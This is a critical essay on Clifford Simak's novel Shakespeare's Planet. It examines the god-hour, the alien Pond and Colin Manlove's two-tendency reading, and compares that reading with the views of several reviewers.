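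The next evening, in chapter 12, Horton is inside Shakespeare's house, where Carnivore trusts the stone roof to keep out the worst. This time Horton feels himself being absorbed. He struggles to remain himself, fails, and tries at least to learn what he is turning into. He again glimpses the whole universe and its purpose, but his mind revolts at the idea that anyone could know such things. He comes round curled up on the floor with his arms over his head, and pushes Nicodemus's helping hands away.

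Carnivore says the god-hour comes almost every day, a little later each time. Shakespeare, who experienced it for years, describes it in a long note that Elayne reads aloud in chapter 20. He came to accept that it could take a man out of himself for a while, though he thought nobody would choose this too often. Sometimes it opened him to the universe and sometimes to his own past, including fantasies he had buried in shame. He could not decide which was worse.

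On the third evening Horton also revisits his own past. After the bean field of his childhood, he sees Shakespeare's skull hanging in a mist, and they talk. The skull says that people are lost because they have lost Earth. It tells Horton to take his questions to Pond, which Shakespeare never did because he feared what he might hear. Elayne, meanwhile, stands on a kind of cosmic summit with all the love and cruelty of the universe spread out below her, but the vision fades just as she is about to understand it. She calls the experience dreadful and marvellous, and Nicodemus times it at just under 15 minutes.

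Colin Manlove, in his chapter on the novel in *Science Fiction: Ten Explorations* (1986), says that all the organic characters feel the god-hour. Nicodemus feels it too, and describes a mental punch that misses and only grazes him. He thinks it hits biological brains harder, but Ship's three living brains are also only grazed, as the grande dame points out in chapter 25. The scientist says their disciplined minds dodged it by instinct, and he believes they would learn more from it than anyone else if they let it in. So the three minds instinctively avoid an experience that could dissolve their separate selves, although they have been trying for centuries to merge into one.

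### Pond

When Horton scoops up some of Pond in chapter 16, the liquid holds together in his hand and leaves his palm dry. In chapter 24 he returns alone in the dark and speaks to Pond aloud. Pond answers in pictures. Horton seems to drift, without a body, towards a blue planet covered entirely in liquid. A huge globe of the liquid rises from the surface, drags him behind it through space and drops a smaller globe at another world. Pond is a colony that began this way.

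Pond then shows Horton lines running from all the colonies to a single point. Horton asks whether there is only one Pond and the liquid in front of him is an extension of a single life. He feels a wave of contentment in reply. Manlove goes further and says that Pond exists whole in its smallest part. The text doesn't quite support this, and Pond would have less need of what it shows Horton next if every drop were complete in itself.

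In the picture, jagged lines like lightning run from the home planet to the colonies. One strikes Ship, bounces off and hits Horton between the eyes, and he feels himself scattered across the universe again. He concludes that the god-hour works like a nervous system. Its signal reminds each colony that it still belongs to the whole, and anybody living near a colony receives it too. Shakespeare had guessed correctly that it was aimed at something nearby. Manlove traces the signal to Pond's "orbiting parent", but in chapter 24 the lines come from the distant home planet.

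This time the scattering brings Horton peace. He has come to Pond by choice and has some idea what is happening, which may be why he no longer fights it. But he is ashamed that something in his mind still warns him not to expose his soul to anything he hasn't tested. He works out that a jar of Pond on board would bring the god-hour to Ship and to himself wherever they went. He decides that Pond means this as a gift and may want something human in return, perhaps a point of view or a standard of ethics, and the thought makes him proud.

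Horton imagines something very different from melding. To meld, Ship's three minds have to forget that they were ever three. Pond is already one mind, but nothing it shows Horton requires him to stop being Horton, and a human point of view would be worth little to Pond if he did.

### Manlove's two sides of the book

Manlove finds two opposite tendencies in the novel. He calls the first "evolutionary", meaning that the characters develop morally by reaching out to one another and loosening their hold on the self. Horton is at first terrified by his distance from Earth. He owes his life to the number on his compartment, and has to get used to being nobody in particular. The god-hours strip him of his defences, and Pond shows him a being that can travel everywhere and still be at rest. Manlove even includes the novel's many meals in this pattern, because eating merges one identity with another.

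In this reading, Shakespeare is the man who refuses to give up his separate self. He hates and tricks his only friend, thinks Pond is evil, and withdraws into himself. Manlove thinks the planet is rightly named after him because it is as closed as he was.

Manlove calls the other tendency "static" and argues that Simak's imagination works best on a single, isolated thing. The first three chapters introduce strangers with no visible connection, and the story hardly leaves one small valley. The dragon is suspended in time inside its cube. Once Simak explains a mystery and brings it into the group, it tends to lose its force, so Pond is more impressive as a stinking menace than as a friend. Manlove finds the same tendency in the prose, where short sentences each add one fact, like a child's clip-on bricks.

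The two tendencies conflict at the end, when the characters scatter as soon as they have learned to understand one another. Manlove compares this to a theory he finds in Shakespeare's notes, in which the universe explodes outwards and later falls back together, though the note in chapter 20 describes only the explosion. He doesn't try to reconcile the two tendencies. He thinks they make this "a more complex and more honest, if sometimes more contradictory book" than many of Simak's others, which often end with a home or a happy company of aliens.

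### How well the reading fits

Manlove is too hard on Shakespeare when he says that Shakespeare neither explored the planet nor struggled to escape. In chapter 11, Carnivore describes Shakespeare clearing paths through the ruined settlement and bringing things home from it. In chapter 5, we hear that Shakespeare repeatedly tried to mend the tunnel, and punched and kicked it when nothing worked. He also more or less came to terms with the god-hour. Manlove is right that Shakespeare avoided Pond and never trusted Carnivore.

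Manlove also overstates the harmony before the ending. He suggests that the tunnel opens, symbolically, once everyone has learned to communicate fully and Ship's minds have begun to meld. But the three minds are no closer than before, and Horton is still hiding things. He has misled Carnivore about Shakespeare's notes. In chapter 23 he doesn't mention his talk with the skull, partly because it would frighten Carnivore. His last kindness to Carnivore is a false assurance about Ship. Their friendship depends partly on Horton keeping things to himself, which nobody can do in the god-hour.

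The passage that best supports Manlove is in chapter 16, where Horton stands beside Pond, thinking about Elayne, and wonders whether the way to stop feeling lost is "to no longer need a home". Manlove takes this as a step towards giving up the self. But Elayne can do without a home because she is so sure of who she is. Horton is thinking of what she told him in chapter 15, that a mapper needs a sense of her own worth strong enough to sustain her anywhere.

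Elayne is also not quite as self-sufficient as she claims. In chapter 24 she comes to meet Horton on the path because she is frightened, and she asks him to spend the night with her, saying that they are the only two humans there and need each other. She offers to let him pretend she is Helen, the crewmate he loved, but he refuses, so their closeness depends on his seeing her as a distinct person.

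The partings follow from what each character wants. Carnivore wants a warrior's death, but in chapter 21 he says he cannot bear to die with nobody there to think "poor Carnivore". He dies as a hunter and among friends, so his death fits both sides of Manlove's reading. Elayne's departure fits the second side more clearly, because she puts her work before company, as she said mappers must.

Horton's departure is harder to interpret. Manlove asks why he leaves a planet that is now safe to live on, when his mission was to find one. A practical answer is that everyone else is leaving and one man cannot found a colony. Ship is still on the ground when the book ends, not hurtling through the void as at the beginning, as Manlove claims. Manlove also never mentions Horton's jar of Pond. If Horton has understood Pond correctly, he has chosen to take the god-hour with him.

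The jar makes the ending less lonely than Manlove suggests, but it leaves mostly open whether the novel favours giving up the separate self. Ship means to put Horton back into cold sleep soon, and Simak doesn't say whether a frozen man can feel the god-hour. The monk is uneasy about having Pond aboard, but the scientist wants it there and says Nicodemus can always throw the jar out if they regret the decision.

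### What reviewers made of the book

Kirkus Reviews (1976) saw the separateness that interests Manlove as bad workmanship. It granted that Simak could create serviceable characters but complained that he "fails to get them functioning as a cast". It also found the tone uncertain and the effects disjointed.

SFBook's 2005 review, *Shakespeare's Planet*, objects that the characters mostly sit around waiting for Nicodemus to mend the tunnel. The reviewer wanted to see characters react to events, but the ideas come out in discussions, in the private talk of the three minds and in Shakespeare's notes. It also complains that the climax is over in a moment and leaves too much unexplained, including who built the tunnels, what the monster was and how Shakespeare came to be there. The last complaint is only partly fair, because in chapter 5 Carnivore says that Shakespeare came through the tunnel to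 hide from people who accused him of harming them. We never learn what he was supposed to have done.

Other readers have liked the book for its ideas and its aliens. The blog post *Interstellar castaway on a mysterious world* (2022), by someone who has read at least three-quarters of Simak's work, places it among his best novels, though below *Way Station* and *City*. It praises how he parcels out the clues and his interest in friendship between humans and aliens. Friendship describes Horton's dealings with Pond well, but it fits Carnivore less well, since for most of the book the others wonder how to avoid taking him with them.

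Parks agrees with Kirkus that the cast never coheres, but he doesn't mind. He reads the characters as points of view and enjoys the book for what they have to say, though some of their behaviour, such as Horton's reaction on first meeting Elayne, makes no sense to him. This is a fair defence of the dialogue. Horton and Elayne's argument about faith in chapter 18, for example, depends more on their two outlooks than on their being rounded characters.

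Even if the characters are only there to express ideas, they should respond to each other's views, and they don't do this with Pond, so Kirkus's complaint holds. Horton has just received an offer that could change the rest of his life, but when Elayne finds him on the path, they talk about her forebodings instead. The ship's three minds discuss the offer in the next chapter, but Horton can't hear them.

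Manlove's answer is more ambitious, because he treats the disconnection as part of the design. This accounts well for the partings and the puzzling opening chapters, but it could excuse almost anything. Manlove also counts the plot's accidents as part of the pattern, since they are as random as journeys by tunnel, and by that reasoning no coincidence could be a fault. He does concede that the story gives Horton and Ship too little reason to stay on the planet as long as they do.

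Some of the things the novel leaves unexplained are useful to the story. Nobody knows who built the tunnels, which is why Elayne leaves. The mystery around the monster is less useful. It hatches during the three days of Horton's visit, and nobody discovers why. Horton can only suppose that evil may have no shape, and even Manlove finds the remarks about evil rather foreign to the rest of the novel.
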